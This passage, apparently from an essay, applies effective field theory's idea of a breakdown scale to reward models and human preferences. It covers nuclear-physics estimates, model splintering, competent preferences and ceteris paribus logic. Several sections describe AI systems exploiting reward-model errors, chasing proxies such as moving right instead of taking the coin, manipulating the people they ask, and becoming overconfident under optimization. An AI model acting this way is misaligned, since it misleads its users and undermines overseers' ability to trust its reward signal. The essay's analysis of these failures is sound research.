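| Reinert, Krebs and Epelbaum, cutoff 500 MeV | 490 ± 30 | 580 ± 30 | 610 ± 20 |
| Epelbaum, Krebs and Meißner, cutoff 0.9 fm | 520 ± 40 | 730 ± 40 | 840 ± 30 |
| Entem, Machleidt and Nosyk, cutoff 500 MeV | 530 ± 40 | 590 ± 30 | 810 ± 30 |

The estimate settles only for the first version. Across the six versions that Millican and colleagues studied in detail, the estimates at the highest available order run from 580 to 840 MeV, although each has a stated error of only 10 to 30 MeV. The estimates also depend on the assumed form of Q. When Millican and colleagues raised its low-energy scale from 138 to 200 MeV, the first version's estimate rose from 610 to 710 MeV, but the results of their diagnostic tests barely changed. The stated errors therefore depend on modelling choices that can shift the estimate by more than the errors themselves. The 2026 work on light nuclei gives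 a range of 600–750 MeV for modern versions, which seems to reflect the uncertainty better than any single interval.

### One theory, several scales

The breakdown scale also depends on which quantity the theory is used to predict. *Inferring the breakdown scales of the chiral expansions for g_A and m_N* (Ekström, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to two properties of a single nucleon (a proton or neutron), using expansions in the pion's mass. For the nucleon's mass, the estimated scale was 491 MeV, with a 68% interval of 401 to 551. For its axial coupling, which affects the rate of beta decay, two sets of input constants gave 251 MeV (201 to 271) and 211 MeV (181 to 231).

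The likely reason is that this version of the theory omits the Delta, an excited state of the nucleon only about 290 MeV above it. The omission affects the axial coupling much more than the mass. Ekström and colleagues add that the expansion stops being useful well before the breakdown scale, where all the terms are equally large.

"Pionless" theory, a simpler nuclear theory, allows a check against an expected answer. It leaves out even the pions, so it should fail at around the pion's mass of 138 MeV. In *The breakdown scale of pionless effective field theory in the three-nucleon sector*, Ekström and Platter (2025) estimated this breakdown scale from neutrons striking deuterons (nuclei made of one proton and one neutron) and obtained a most probable value near 100 MeV. Their earlier work on neutrons striking protons had given about 190 MeV. Combining the two gave a median of 135 MeV and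 a 68% interval of 108 to 166 MeV. The combined figure is close to the pion's mass because it averages one estimate above it and one below, and the separate 68% intervals did not overlap at the highest order. I think this supports the rough size of the scale, but little more.

Estimates of the breakdown scale that disagree between orders can also reveal a problem with how the theory's terms are organized. In *Bayesian analysis of nucleon-nucleon scattering data in pionless effective field theory*, Bub, Piarulli and colleagues (2024) fitted the constants of a pionless theory together with its breakdown scale, using a simple power counting based on the dimensions of each term. The 95% interval for the scale was 50 to 63 MeV at a low order and 72 to 89 MeV at a higher one. Because these intervals do not overlap, the researchers concluded that this power counting gives inconsistent results. This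 kind of warning can appear while the theory is still being used at low energy, unlike a violation of unitarity.

### Fits to collider data

At the Large Hadron Collider, physicists look for particles too heavy to produce directly. One method is to take the Standard Model, the established theory of particle physics, add terms that represent the low-energy effects of these particles, and fit the terms' coefficients to data. Contino and colleagues argue that physicists can fit the coefficients without knowing what the new particles are, but need assumptions about the particles' masses and couplings to judge whether the fit is valid.

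Proton collisions make the problem worse because they cover a wide range of energies. The effects of the added terms often grow with energy, so the most energetic collisions can be the most informative, but the expansion is also least reliable for them. Contino and colleagues propose choosing a candidate mass Λ for the new particles and using only collisions with energies below κΛ, where κ is a fraction smaller than one. The neglected terms then cause a relative error of roughly κ², or 9% for κ = 0.3. Discarding the other collisions weakens the resulting limits. Experimenters must also publish limits for several maximum energies, because a single limit from all the collisions cannot be reinterpreted for a lighter particle.

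Their worked example is the production of a W boson together with a Higgs boson. They compared three hypothetical heavy particles, with masses of 1, 2 and 7 TeV (1 TeV is 1,000 GeV) and couplings of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.75. The ratio of coupling to mass is the same for all three, so the effective theory has the same leading coefficients and makes the same leading predictions. But those predictions fail at a different energy for each particle. If the fit includes collisions up to 3 TeV, the rough estimate of its error is (3/7)², or 18%, for the heaviest particle. For the other two, 3 TeV is greater than the particle's mass, so the expansion parameter exceeds one and the estimate is meaningless.

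### What the practice relies on

These methods depend on four conditions, and whether human preferences meet them is a separate question.

Physicists need a known ordering variable, a measurable quantity that tells them which terms are small. For the pendulum it is the angle. Even in nuclear physics the choice is not entirely settled, because momentum and the pion's mass both matter and nobody has derived the right way to combine them. Millican and colleagues tried three formulas for Q, none of which came from an analysis of the underlying equations. (For an optimized reward model, KL divergence is one candidate for the role.)

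An effective theory also needs a separation of scales, a wide gap between the scale at which it is used and the scale of whatever it omits. Early studies of beta decay involved energies below 10 MeV, about 8,000 times less than the mass of the W boson, so the corrections to Fermi's theory were below two parts in a hundred million. The gap is much narrower in nuclear physics. With a breakdown scale of Λ = 600 MeV and coefficients of about 1, the first omitted term after Q⁵ is 0.015% at the lowest momenta, but over 9% at 405 MeV, the highest momentum that Millican and colleagues considered.

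Known symmetries limit which terms can appear in an expansion. A pendulum's period is the same whether it is released from the left or the right, so the formula for the period can contain only even powers of the release angle. In the nuclear expansion, symmetry rules out the term proportional to Q. Without such rules, physicists would have more unknown terms to fit and could not tell whether a missing correction was zero or had not been measured.

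The remaining condition is that the coefficients are neither very large nor very small once the expansion parameter is factored out. Physicists call this naturalness. Melendez and colleagues say they have no general proof that naturalness carries over from a theory's constants to its predictions, so they check it in each application. Naturalness can fail even when the expansion as a whole converges. Contino and colleagues describe cases in which a symmetry suppresses the leading correction, or an accidental cancellation nearly removes it, while the next correction keeps its normal size. The first omitted term is then a poor estimate of the error, because a later term is larger.

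## Human preferences as an effective theory

A reward model has a limited domain of validity because it is a fitted approximation. Some AI safety researchers make a stronger claim. They argue that the preferences it approximates have a limited domain too, because a description of what a person wants is itself an effective theory. The argument has four premises:

1. To say that a person prefers A to B is to use a simplified model of that person, and the model is worth using only as far as it predicts what the person says and does.
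2. Every such model works over a limited range of situations. Beyond that range, models that fit the person's ordinary behaviour equally well disagree, or their concepts stop applying.
3. A system that optimizes for what one of these models favours will leave the range if the model gives high scores to something outside it.
4. Outside the range, a high score is not evidence of a good outcome.

The conclusion is that an AI system should keep outcomes inside the range, or improve its model of people before going further. The premises do not establish that researchers can find the edge of the range the way physicists find a breakdown scale, since a theory can have an edge that nobody knows how to calculate.

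### Competent preferences

Charlie Steiner's *Goodhart: Endgame* (2021) concludes a series of essays on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimizes for it. In it, Steiner compares human values to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature while ignoring the size of its molecules and the attraction between them. The law is accurate for the air in a room but inaccurate for a gas about to condense. Engineers use it despite this limit and don't assume it is fundamental. Steiner sees "she likes dancing" as the same kind of regularity.

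He calls a preference competent if treating the person as having it helps to predict them across a wide range of circumstances. One way to measure competence is to take the number of bits a model saves in recording the person's behaviour and subtract the number needed to describe the model. In an invented example, someone chooses between one banana and two on 100 occasions. Recording the choices without a model takes 100 bits. If the person takes two bananas 90% of the time, a model that predicts this cuts the record to 47 bits. If the model takes 20 bits to describe, its competence is 100 − 47 − 20 = 33 bits. If the person takes two bananas only 60% of the time, the model saves 3 bits but still takes 20 to describe, so it is worse than no model.

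Even in the 60% case, the person may sincerely say that they prefer two bananas. Steiner would look for other signs of trouble. The answer might change with the wording of the question or the order in which the person heard the arguments for and against. Similar people might disagree, and assuming the preference might explain nothing else about this person.

A competent preference need not be satisfied. Someone who has only ever received one banana can competently prefer two, if that explains how they react to getting one. Competence also doesn't measure importance, because people can care deeply about something too vague to predict much of what they do. Steiner admits that the definition has gaps. The candidate models have to describe the person as an agent, and he has no precise test for whether a model does. They must also use a common-sense notion of which actions are open to people,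 or not having cured cancer would count as a preference for cancer.

Steiner's example of an easy case is a story about dolphins whose trainers gave them fish for each piece of trash they removed from the pool. The dolphins learned to hoard trash and tear it up so they could deliver it piece by piece. A model with three variables explains what happened: how much trash is in the pool, whether the dolphins are delivering any, and whether they get fish. Practically every reasonable model of the trainers implies that they wanted a clean pool, so the incentive clearly failed. He calls this a one-sided competent preference.

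Many preferences conflict with each other. A person can competently want both bacon and a slim figure, and any outcome will leave one of these wishes unmet. Outputs that people cannot evaluate at all are harder still. People have no competent preference against such an output, even if they feel that something has gone wrong.

### Staying where both models hold

In *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)*, Roger Dearnaley (2023) argues that an AI good enough to do science will respect the limits of its models for its own reasons. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches skilled people at most tasks.) He considers only value learners, which are systems that try to learn what people prefer while acting on their best current estimate.

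The argument starts from scientific practice. Each field uses its own approximate models rather than deriving everything from a more fundamental theory. Chemists, for example, do not derive reactions from the Standard Model, and ecologists do not derive food webs from chemistry. A competent scientist also knows roughly where the field's models stop working. A value learner needs physical models to predict what an action will cause and models of human utility to predict whether people will be happy with the result. If the outcome falls outside the range where either kind of model works, the learner cannot tell how good the action is, so it should avoid such outcomes except in cautious experiments and desperate gambles. It also has a motive to study people, since a better model of their preferences expands the range of actions it can take. Dearnaley suggests that technical progress might then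 be limited by how fast AI systems can survey people about what they want.

Dearnaley distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Under stochastic uncertainty, a gambler knows the odds from a trusted model, as with a fair die, and can choose bets sensibly and expect at least to break even. Under Knightian uncertainty, the gambler does not know which model applies, or what its parameters are, and has to guess the odds. Dearnaley treats logical uncertainty, where the right model is known but would take too much computation to use, much like Knightian uncertainty.

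Guesswork adds random errors to decisions, and these mostly do harm in a world that people have already arranged to suit themselves. A student who knows the answers to a five-option multiple-choice test would score about 20% by guessing instead. Guessing would help only a student who was choosing wrong answers on purpose. Dearnaley concludes that an agent should be pessimistic about Knightian uncertainty but can gamble on stochastic uncertainty.

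Dearnaley also admits that the limits of a model's range are subject to Knightian uncertainty. Someone can always invent a contrived hypothesis under which the model fails in some narrow, untested gap, no matter how many tests it has passed. Often the only defence is that the hypothesis looks much more complicated than successful theories in the field. An agent that follows his rule therefore stays inside the range it believes the model has. It can reduce its doubts about a physical model by experiment, but to reduce its doubts about preferences it has to consult people, which helps only if they have an answer.

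### Wrong answers and missing answers

A model of preferences can fail because it gets a settled human preference wrong. Stuart Armstrong, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes an example in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). Agents learned to play a simple platform game in which the coin was always at the far right. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the right. The designers had wanted the agents to get the coin, but the training data did not distinguish that goal from running to the right.

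A model can also break down because the concepts people used to state a preference no longer apply. Armstrong's main example is happiness. The happy people we know tend to have friends, good health, some freedom of action and a continuous sense of who they are, but future technology could separate these traits. Armstrong holds that there is currently no answer to whether a being with no continuity of experience would count as happy, and that people will have to choose one. He thinks some choices are worse than others, since statues of smiling people plainly should not count. The concept of honour has already undergone a similar separation. If Homer had programmed an AI to increase honour, it would later have had to choose between reputation, chastity, vengeance and personal integrity.

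The two breakdowns need different remedies. More labels would have taught the game-playing agents about the coin, but they cannot reveal a preference that nobody has formed, even though people may well supply labels if asked. The difference also affects the definition of validity. A reward model's error is its distance from the true reward, so the error is undefined where people have no settled preference. A developer can stipulate that such inputs are outside the domain, but has to recognize them first.

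Existing training data contains candidates. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets of human ratings. In one of them, PRISM, it found 44 cases in which someone rated the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. It classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, which are answers from people with no real opinion, and 14 as constructed preferences, which people assemble on the spot from whatever seems relevant. One rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because neutrality can look either balanced or evasive. Of the other five cases, four looked like mistakes in doing the task and one like a real but unsettled view.

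These proportions come from cases selected for inconsistency, so they don't measure how common missing preferences are. The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains harm ratings for prompts. When the same person rated two prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently. The percentage comes from only three pairs of prompts, and the two reactor requests are not quite equivalent, so some of the differences may be legitimate. Carelessness could also explain some of them, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

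If this reading is right, a theory of preferences can fail in the middle of its range as well as at the edge, since a greeting is about as ordinary as an input can be. That failure is harmless because little depends on how a greeting scores. More depends on harm ratings, where removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

Raters can each be consistent without sharing a preference. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repeat test, and so will one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", but averaging their scores mixes answers to two different questions.

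### When concepts come apart

In a short post, Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman (2022) define model splintering, Armstrong's term, as what happens when features and concepts that are valid in one model of the world break down in the move to another. Reward splintering, or value splintering, happens when a reward or preference stated in those concepts becomes invalid as a result. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to extend a concept from the old model to the new one.

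In Armstrong's formal version, a model is a triple

M = (F, E, Q)

where F is a set of features, E is the set of environments in which the model is valid, and Q gives the probabilities of some features given others. For the ideal gas law, F contains pressure, volume, temperature and the amount of gas, E is the range of ordinary conditions, and Q is the law itself. A refinement covers at least the same environments and does better by some standard, such as accuracy. An agent that refines its model must translate its old reward into the new features. If all the natural translations nearly agree, the reward has survived. If they disagree, it has splintered.

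In a toy example, a person clicks a button after each conversation with an AI system to say whether they are happy with it. In the training data, the reward is 1 for a happy click and 0 otherwise.

The system first learns to detect whether people arrive in a good mood, which improves its predictions without making the meaning of the reward ambiguous. Next it learns to recognize smiles, which match happy clicks almost perfectly in the training data. The reward could now stand for either, but this makes no practical difference as long as the same behaviour produces both. Then the system encounters people who leave smiling without clicking, and bored people who click at random. The reward has now splintered, because pursuing clicks and pursuing smiles call for different behaviour.

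Armstrong proposes a measure of how badly:

Σ f(r)·m(r) − m( Σ f(r)·r )

Here r is a candidate reward, f(r) is its weight (higher for simple candidates that fit the labelled data), and m(r) is the highest expected score on r that any policy can achieve. The formula compares optimizing each candidate separately with optimizing their weighted mixture. Suppose clicks and smiles each have a weight of one half. If one policy can score 1 on both, the result is 1 − 1 = 0. If instead a policy optimized for either one scores 1 on it and 0 on the other, and the best compromise scores 0.6 on both, the result is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Armstrong suggests that the system should become cautious or ask for advice once the value passes some threshold.

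The measure covers only candidates that the system has generated, and Armstrong told AXRP that generating the right extrapolation may be harder than picking it out afterwards. The measure also does not distinguish error from an absence of preferences. Clicks and smiles could produce a gap of 0.4 whether people have a settled wish that the system has not identified or no settled wish at all.

A reader of the post by Armstrong and Gorman asked how splintering differs from underspecification, where many machine-learning models fit the data equally well. The two hardly differ in the coin game, because one more labelled example could show which goal the designers meant. Splintering matters as a separate idea in cases like the being without continuity of experience, where no existing fact about people's preferences would determine the label.

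### Many models of one person

Steiner denies that there is a single correct account of what a person wants, even in principle, because complete knowledge of their brain would still allow different reasonable inferences about their desires. This is a stronger claim than Armstrong's examples require.

This changes how Steiner states Goodhart's law. His version, which he calls Relative Goodhart, describes one model of a person diverging from other reasonable models under optimization, rather than a proxy diverging from the person's true values. The domain of validity is then the region where those models roughly agree. Steiner thinks the whole notion of human preference breaks down when optimizers go outside this region. He therefore rejects the hope, which someone who believes in true values may hold, that a wonderful outcome exists there that only the correct model could identify.

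Steiner illustrates this with a choice of meal, in which ten models of a person's tastes agree about ordinary food. Nine of them rate a certain unusual meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, so a system that maximizes the average will serve this meal rather than one that all ten models rate at 9. That might be a reasonable gamble if one of the models were true and each were equally likely to be the true one. If none of them is true, there is no special reason to trust the tenth, and Steiner would give more weight to the pessimistic ratings.

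Steiner supports this rule by appealing to meta-preferences, which are preferences about how others should infer, describe and reconcile one's preferences. People have many of these, such as not wanting habits they consider addictions to be counted as wishes. Someone who likes both sugar and dancing does not want a helper to conclude that they should stay at home eating sugar for ever. Steiner thinks people also want to keep the world in states where reasonable ways of understanding people agree, and he offers no deeper justification.

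The reasoning is circular, as Steiner acknowledges, because an AI system would have to infer meta-preferences from the same words and actions as everything else. Meta-preferences also have limited ranges and can conflict, so they cannot supply a fixed outer boundary. His unsolved problems include how to elicit meta-preferences and how to turn them into changes in a learning procedure.

### How far the physics carries over

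Physicists can estimate a breakdown scale because they know which variable orders the terms of their theory. Nobody has found such a variable for preferences. KL divergence is easy to compute, but it measures how far a policy's output probabilities have moved, which is a poor guide to whether human concepts still apply. Suppose a policy used to choose at random among 1,000 equally good phrasings of each answer and now always uses the same one. Its KL divergence from the original policy is 6.9 nats, although nothing anyone cares about has changed. If a policy instead raises the probability of one bizarre answer from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the divergence is only about 0.013 nats.

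Daniel Filan, the AXRP interviewer, pointed out that the Bitcoin blockchain is longer almost every day than it has ever been, so by that measure the world is always outside its past range. Armstrong agreed that splintering of this kind never stops, but replied that it rarely matters, because human values do not depend on the length of a blockchain. Filan then asked how an AI system would know that. The data so far fit two hypotheses equally well: that a person wants a high bank balance, and that the person wants a high balance until the blockchain reaches some length and a low one afterwards. A cautious mixture of the two doesn't help, because they imply opposite actions once the blockchain reaches that length.

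Armstrong's answer appeals to simplicity, to the fact that no other human value flips in this way, and to meta-preferences, since people would say they do not want their values to flip. He compares the puzzle to the ordinary problem of induction. That seems partly right, since people use gas laws even though the laws might fail at some later date. But physicists can tell from their equations that temperature matters and the date does not, whereas listing the features that matter to people already requires a partial theory of their values. Without an ordering variable, we also cannot ask whether the omitted considerations are far away in scale, or whether their coefficients are about 1.

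Human preferences also lack a fuller theory to check them against. Fermi's theory approximates a theory with a W boson, and that fuller theory determines what Fermi's should have predicted at high energies. Armstrong warned on AXRP that the analogy with physics may mislead, because extrapolations in physics tend to be unique. He gave temperature as an exception. The everyday idea can be extended to the thermodynamic quantity that relates energy to entropy, or to the neuroscience of feeling hot or cold. The facts don't determine which extension is faithful to the original concept, and an AI system that had promised to keep people warm would need to know which one applies.

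One reply is that values have more structure than this picture allows. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that people can predict one another's preferences about things that have never happened to them. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. The prediction works because people value most things for the sake of others, such as health. He writes the value of an outcome o as

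V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is the value of o in itself, and Impact(o, x) is the difference o makes to the expected value of some further outcome x, according to the person's own beliefs. Suppose that catching flu is worth −10 to someone and avoiding it 0, and that they believe a vaccine cuts their risk from 10% to 4%. The impact of vaccination is −0.4 − (−1.0) = 0.6. If a sore arm costs 0.1, the vaccination is worth 0.5 to them, even if they have never faced the choice.

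Basic values serve here as a fuller theory from which other preferences are derived. This accounts well for preferences that people have but have never shown, and it explains how an AI system could know that people would object to an unprecedented catastrophe. It helps less with splintered concepts. Deciding whether a being without continuity of experience is happy requires r(o) itself, which the formula takes as given. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open the problem of people who want something because of a false belief. If someone smokes only because they think it harmless, the formula correctly implies that they value smoking.

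The most damaging difference from physics is that optimization pushes a policy towards whatever its model of preferences overrates, as with the meal rated at 1,000. Nothing comparable pushes particle collisions towards the energies at which a theory looks best.

The optimizer can also change what it is supposed to measure, whereas physicists do not change a coupling constant by measuring it. Armstrong imagines a system that is meant to make people happy and enforce the law. The law is fixed during training, but a powerful system might be able to influence it, and "enforce the law" would then no longer mean what it did. A system that can predict people's answers might also choose its questions to get particular answers. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) describes human goals as both under-determined and open to manipulation, and argues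 that it is very hard to draw a principled line between advising people and manipulating them.

### When every option is new

A commenter on Steiner's essay objected that sometimes every option available to an AI system is out of distribution. The future differs from the past, and people want AI systems to invent things. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) argues more forcefully that an AI system that avoids all unprecedented behaviour could not compete with reckless systems without that restriction. Doing nothing does not avoid the problem either, since the world changes anyway.

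The objection defeats a crude rule against novelty, but it is weaker against a rule based on whether models of human preferences still agree. A new vaccine is unprecedented, but what people want from it is familiar. Likewise, the ideal gas law works for gases in containers that nobody has tested. Steiner is mainly concerned with situations that an optimizer has selected because a model of preferences produces odd results there, and an AI system can invent a good deal without seeking those out.

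Some new situations do strain the concepts people use to express their preferences, and people have coped with this before. Armstrong's favourite example on AXRP is how the declaration that all men are created equal led to votes for women, which its signatories did not intend. He adds that equal rights have been fairly easy to extend partly because the human species has a sharp boundary. The principle would have been harder to apply if Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, with somewhat different abilities and values. People also judge whether an extension succeeded by the values they hold after it.

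*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gives reason to doubt that an AI system could extend the phrase "human flourishing" to new cases as people do. When people ask whether a strange scenario is an example of human flourishing, they imagine it from several angles and notice how they feel about it. The phrase seems to extend well to new cases because in practice it partly means "good", and people use their full moral judgment to apply it. An AI system that has learned the phrase as a bundle of associations has no such feelings to consult, so it might extend the phrase in ways that people would find blatantly wrong.

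A commenter replied that Claude Opus can already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases, and that much of morality comes from culture, which models can learn. The commenter cited utilitarianism as an idea that hardly anyone found intuitive before the eighteenth century. The essay anticipates part of this in a footnote, where it says that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so a chatbot's good answers about strange futures may be less of an extrapolation than they look. Both sides agree that models can give sensible answers to hypothetical questions, but they disagree about whether those answers would stay sensible in a world as different from today's as today's is from ancient Egypt.

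### Whether to build a utility function

Researchers who accept most of this still disagree about what to build. A utility function gives every outcome a single number, as a scalar reward model does for responses. When a commenter asked Steiner to compare his approach with Armstrong's, he called them very similar, but said he had avoided the word "utility" and was more interested in ways to learn the whole structure of a model of a person. The commenter replied that Armstrong seems to want a utility function in the end because agents that maximize one are in reflective equilibrium, meaning they have no reason of their own to change their goals.

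Armstrong does not believe that a complete human utility function already exists. He told AXRP that human values have no "true essence" to discover, and he proposes constructing something adequate instead. But he wants the construction to look, in retrospect, like an agent learning about fixed values, because theorems show that agents without this property can behave badly. On Steiner's picture of preferences, the result could hide choices about how to model people that those people might have wanted a say in.

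De Font-Reaulx's more practical objection is that a utility function records how much someone values vaccination, but not that they value it because it prevents flu. If a better way of preventing flu appears, we can't tell from the utility function that their interest in the vaccine should fall.

The format also limits the information in a reward model's output. A middling score may mean that people find a response mediocre, or that they have no settled view of it. A developer trying to determine the model's domain of validity needs to distinguish these cases, and would need information other than the score to do so.

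### Does scientific skill bring caution about values?

Dearnaley is optimistic that any AI system capable of threatening humanity could tell when its models had stopped working. A system without this skill would be bad at science, and he thinks it therefore could not improve itself enough to become a threat. On this view, noticing that a model of values is being used outside its range is one more application of a skill that developers need to build for other reasons, so alignment researchers can leave the problem to colleagues who work on capabilities.

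Dearnaley concedes that human preferences belong to the soft sciences, where statistical traps are more common and harder to avoid, and that a system might become powerful through physics and computer science while remaining poor at psychology. He replies that a value learner would recognize this as an urgent problem, and that the statistics and computer science needed to fix it are themselves hard sciences.

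Better statistics would not be enough, contrary to what the reply assumes, because they can improve an estimate of what people prefer but cannot supply a preference that people have not formed. Feedback about errors is also weaker than it is in engineering. An engineer with a bad model of steel finds out when the bridge sags, but a system built on a bad model of human approval may still receive only approval, especially if it has influenced the people it asks.

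A system may also have the skill to detect when its model of preferences fails but no reason to use it. A value learner has a reason because it is trying to satisfy the preferences themselves and treats the model as a fallible guide. A policy trained by reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model earns reward for whatever the model scores highly, and nothing in that objective rewards it for noticing that the model is being used outside its domain of validity. Greater scientific skill could make such a policy better at finding errors in the reward model to exploit.

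Dearnaley's later position is more guarded about delegation. In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), he says he is more hopeful about alignment than he was some years earlier, largely because of how language models have turned out, but is not comfortable leaving AGI to align itself unsupervised.

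## Preferences that hold only other things being equal

Physicists can often state the limit of a theory as a number, but biologists, psychologists and economists usually cannot, because their generalizations fail for many unrelated reasons. They add the qualification "other things being equal", as in "other things being equal, higher demand raises prices". (Economic writers have used the Latin phrase, ceteris paribus, since the thirteenth century.) Philosophers disagree about what the qualification means and whether anyone can test a claim that carries it.

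Preferences usually hold only when other things are equal. Someone who says they prefer confident answers to hedged ones means answers that are otherwise alike, and would not want a wrong answer to sound more certain.

### Held constant, or absent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) distinguishes two meanings of "ceteris paribus". A comparative claim requires other factors to stay the same. For example, "The more a driver has drunk, the likelier an accident" compares situations that differ in blood alcohol but not in road or weather, so it can be raining as long as it rains in both. An exclusive claim requires disturbing factors to be absent. Planets move in ellipses only if no significant force acts on them except the Sun's, and keeping another such force constant is not enough. The law of demand is both comparative and exclusive, since supply must stay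 constant and no government can be fixing the price.

A comparative claim holds fixed only the factors that the change does not influence. For example, alcohol slows a driver's reactions, so comparing drunk and sober drivers with the same reaction time would leave out part of alcohol's effect on driving.

Researchers can test comparative claims with randomized experiments. If they assign a treatment at random, the two groups will differ only by chance in everything else, including factors nobody has thought of. But the result strongly supports the claim only for the population they sampled. The treatment may also have hidden side effects. For example, a new teaching method can beat the old one because its novelty motivates the teachers.

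Few comparative claims hold in all circumstances. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz proved that they can only when the causes involved do not interact. Forces on a body meet this condition, because an extra push adds the same acceleration whatever other forces are acting. In most systems of even moderate complexity, causes do interact, so a comparative claim also needs an exclusive clause, which limits the circumstances in which it applies.

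### The charge of emptiness

An exclusive clause is harmless if it lists the exceptions, but it causes problems when nobody can complete the list. Birds can fly, but not if they are penguins, or newly hatched, or have broken wings, and so on without end. The claim is false without a qualification, but adding "unless something interferes" seems to make it mean only that birds fly except when they don't. Marc Lange compares the empty version to a runner who claims to run a four-minute mile and, after each failure, adds another exception, such as "not on this track" or "not on sunny Tuesdays in March".

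Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey reply that whoever adds "other things being equal" to a claim promises to explain every exception by some factor for which there is independent evidence. John Earman and John Roberts object that this condition is too easy to meet. It would allow "spherical bodies conduct electricity, other things being equal", because the molecular structure of each non-conducting sphere explains why it does not conduct.

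John Stuart Mill's older reply was that such laws describe tendencies. A rising balloon doesn't break the law that heavy bodies tend to fall, because the air is also pushing on it. This explains how scientists can use a law when other things are not equal, provided they know how the tendencies combine, as they do for forces. The objection is that someone still has to say under what conditions a tendency would show itself fully, which brings back the open-ended "other things being equal" clause.

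Other replies appeal to how scientists use the claim. Lange argues that training in a field teaches people which disturbances are common enough and large enough to spoil inferences for the field's purposes, so economists need not mention that a comet could destroy the market. Schurz and Wolfgang Spohn read "other things being equal" as "normally", and Schurz adds that evolution gives "normally" some content, since a species whose members mostly malfunctioned would have died out. James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock ask over what range of interventions a generalization holds, which makes validity a matter of degree.

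Woodward and Hitchcock's approach looks the most useful for reward models, because a developer can make the interventions and observe what happens. Appeals to what is normal or negligible depend on rare disturbances staying rare, but optimization can turn an exception that was negligible in the training data into the usual case.

### Preferences with conditions attached

Georg Henrik von Wright introduced the phrase "other things being equal" into the logic of preference in *The Logic of Preference* (1963). For him, preferring p to q means preferring p without q to q without p whenever everything else is the same. Sven Ove Hansson, in *What Is Ceteris Paribus Preference?* (1996), proposed comparing alternatives that are as similar as possible apart from p and q. Johan van Benthem, Patrick Girard and Olivier Roy, in *Everything Else Being Equal* (2009), built a logic in which each preference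 comes with an explicit list of what has to stay equal. They distinguished this from the reading "other things being normal".

Computer scientists needed a version that software could use. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, introduced a diagram in which each feature of an outcome is a node, and an arrow runs from one feature to another if the preferred value of the second depends on the first. Each node has a table of preferences, all of them holding other things being equal. A small CP-net for a chatbot's answers might have two features and three rules:

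- A correct answer is better than a wrong one.
- If the answer is correct, confident is better than hedged.
- If the answer is wrong, hedged is better than confident.

Comparing answers that differ in only one feature gives a complete ranking, from best to worst: correct and confident, correct and hedged, wrong and hedged, wrong and confident. No score that adds points for correctness to points for confidence can reproduce this ranking, because confidence would have to raise the score of a correct answer and lower the score of a wrong one.

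We can now add length as a feature, with the rule that short is better than long. Almost anyone would prefer a correct, hedged, long answer to a wrong, hedged, short one, but the rules do not settle the comparison, because each answer is better in one feature and the rules do not specify how much each feature matters. A reward model that returns a single number still has to rank the two answers or tie them. If its training data consisted only of comparisons between answers that differ in one feature, the trade-off would come from the fitting procedure rather than the data.

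Conditions can also combine. In an example from *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009), the better value of a third feature depends on whether the first two match, so changing either of them reverses the preference. Finding the best outcome in a CP-net without loops is quick, but deciding whether one outcome beats another can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Scalar reward models avoid this difficulty because comparing two numbers is trivial, but the numbers must reflect the conditions correctly.

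### What a comparison leaves out

Preference data is designed to hold the prompt fixed across both responses, but almost everything else can vary. The label omits the annotator's reason and the background that made the choice sensible, such as whether the claims were true or what the annotator wanted the answer for.

A scalar reward model treats features like Mill's tendencies and combines them in a weighted sum, which works if the features do not interact. The model could still handle an interaction if the network that produces the features supplied one that means "confident and wrong". But the network will learn that feature only if the data contains enough confident errors and it can recognize them as errors.

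Suppose the reward model cannot tell whether a claim is right. Confidence is worth +1 when a claim is right and −1 when it is wrong, so if a share p of confident claims is right, the average value is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. In the training data, the policy made confident claims on 300 of 1,000 questions and was right on 270 of them, so the reward model learns the average, +0.8. Optimization then trains the policy to sound confident on all 1,000 questions, including the 700 on which it had hedged because it was likely to be wrong, and it gets 30 of those 700 right.

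| | In the training data | After optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Confident claims | 300 | 1,000 |
| Share that are right | 90% | 30% |
| True value of confidence, per claim | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Learned value of confidence, per claim | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| True total | +240 | −400 |
| Learned total | +240 | +800 |

The learned weight was accurate on average, and a held-out test from the same source would have confirmed this. But its accuracy depended on an unstated condition, and optimizing for confidence violated that condition.

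With a tolerance of 0.2 points per claim, the weight is valid as long as at least 80% of confident claims are right, and it has the wrong sign below 50%. A developer could monitor this accuracy by checking a sample of the policy's claims. The condition on accuracy is easy to state in hindsight, but it is hard to know in advance to monitor it, because a real reward model depends on a great many such conditions.

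### When features travel together

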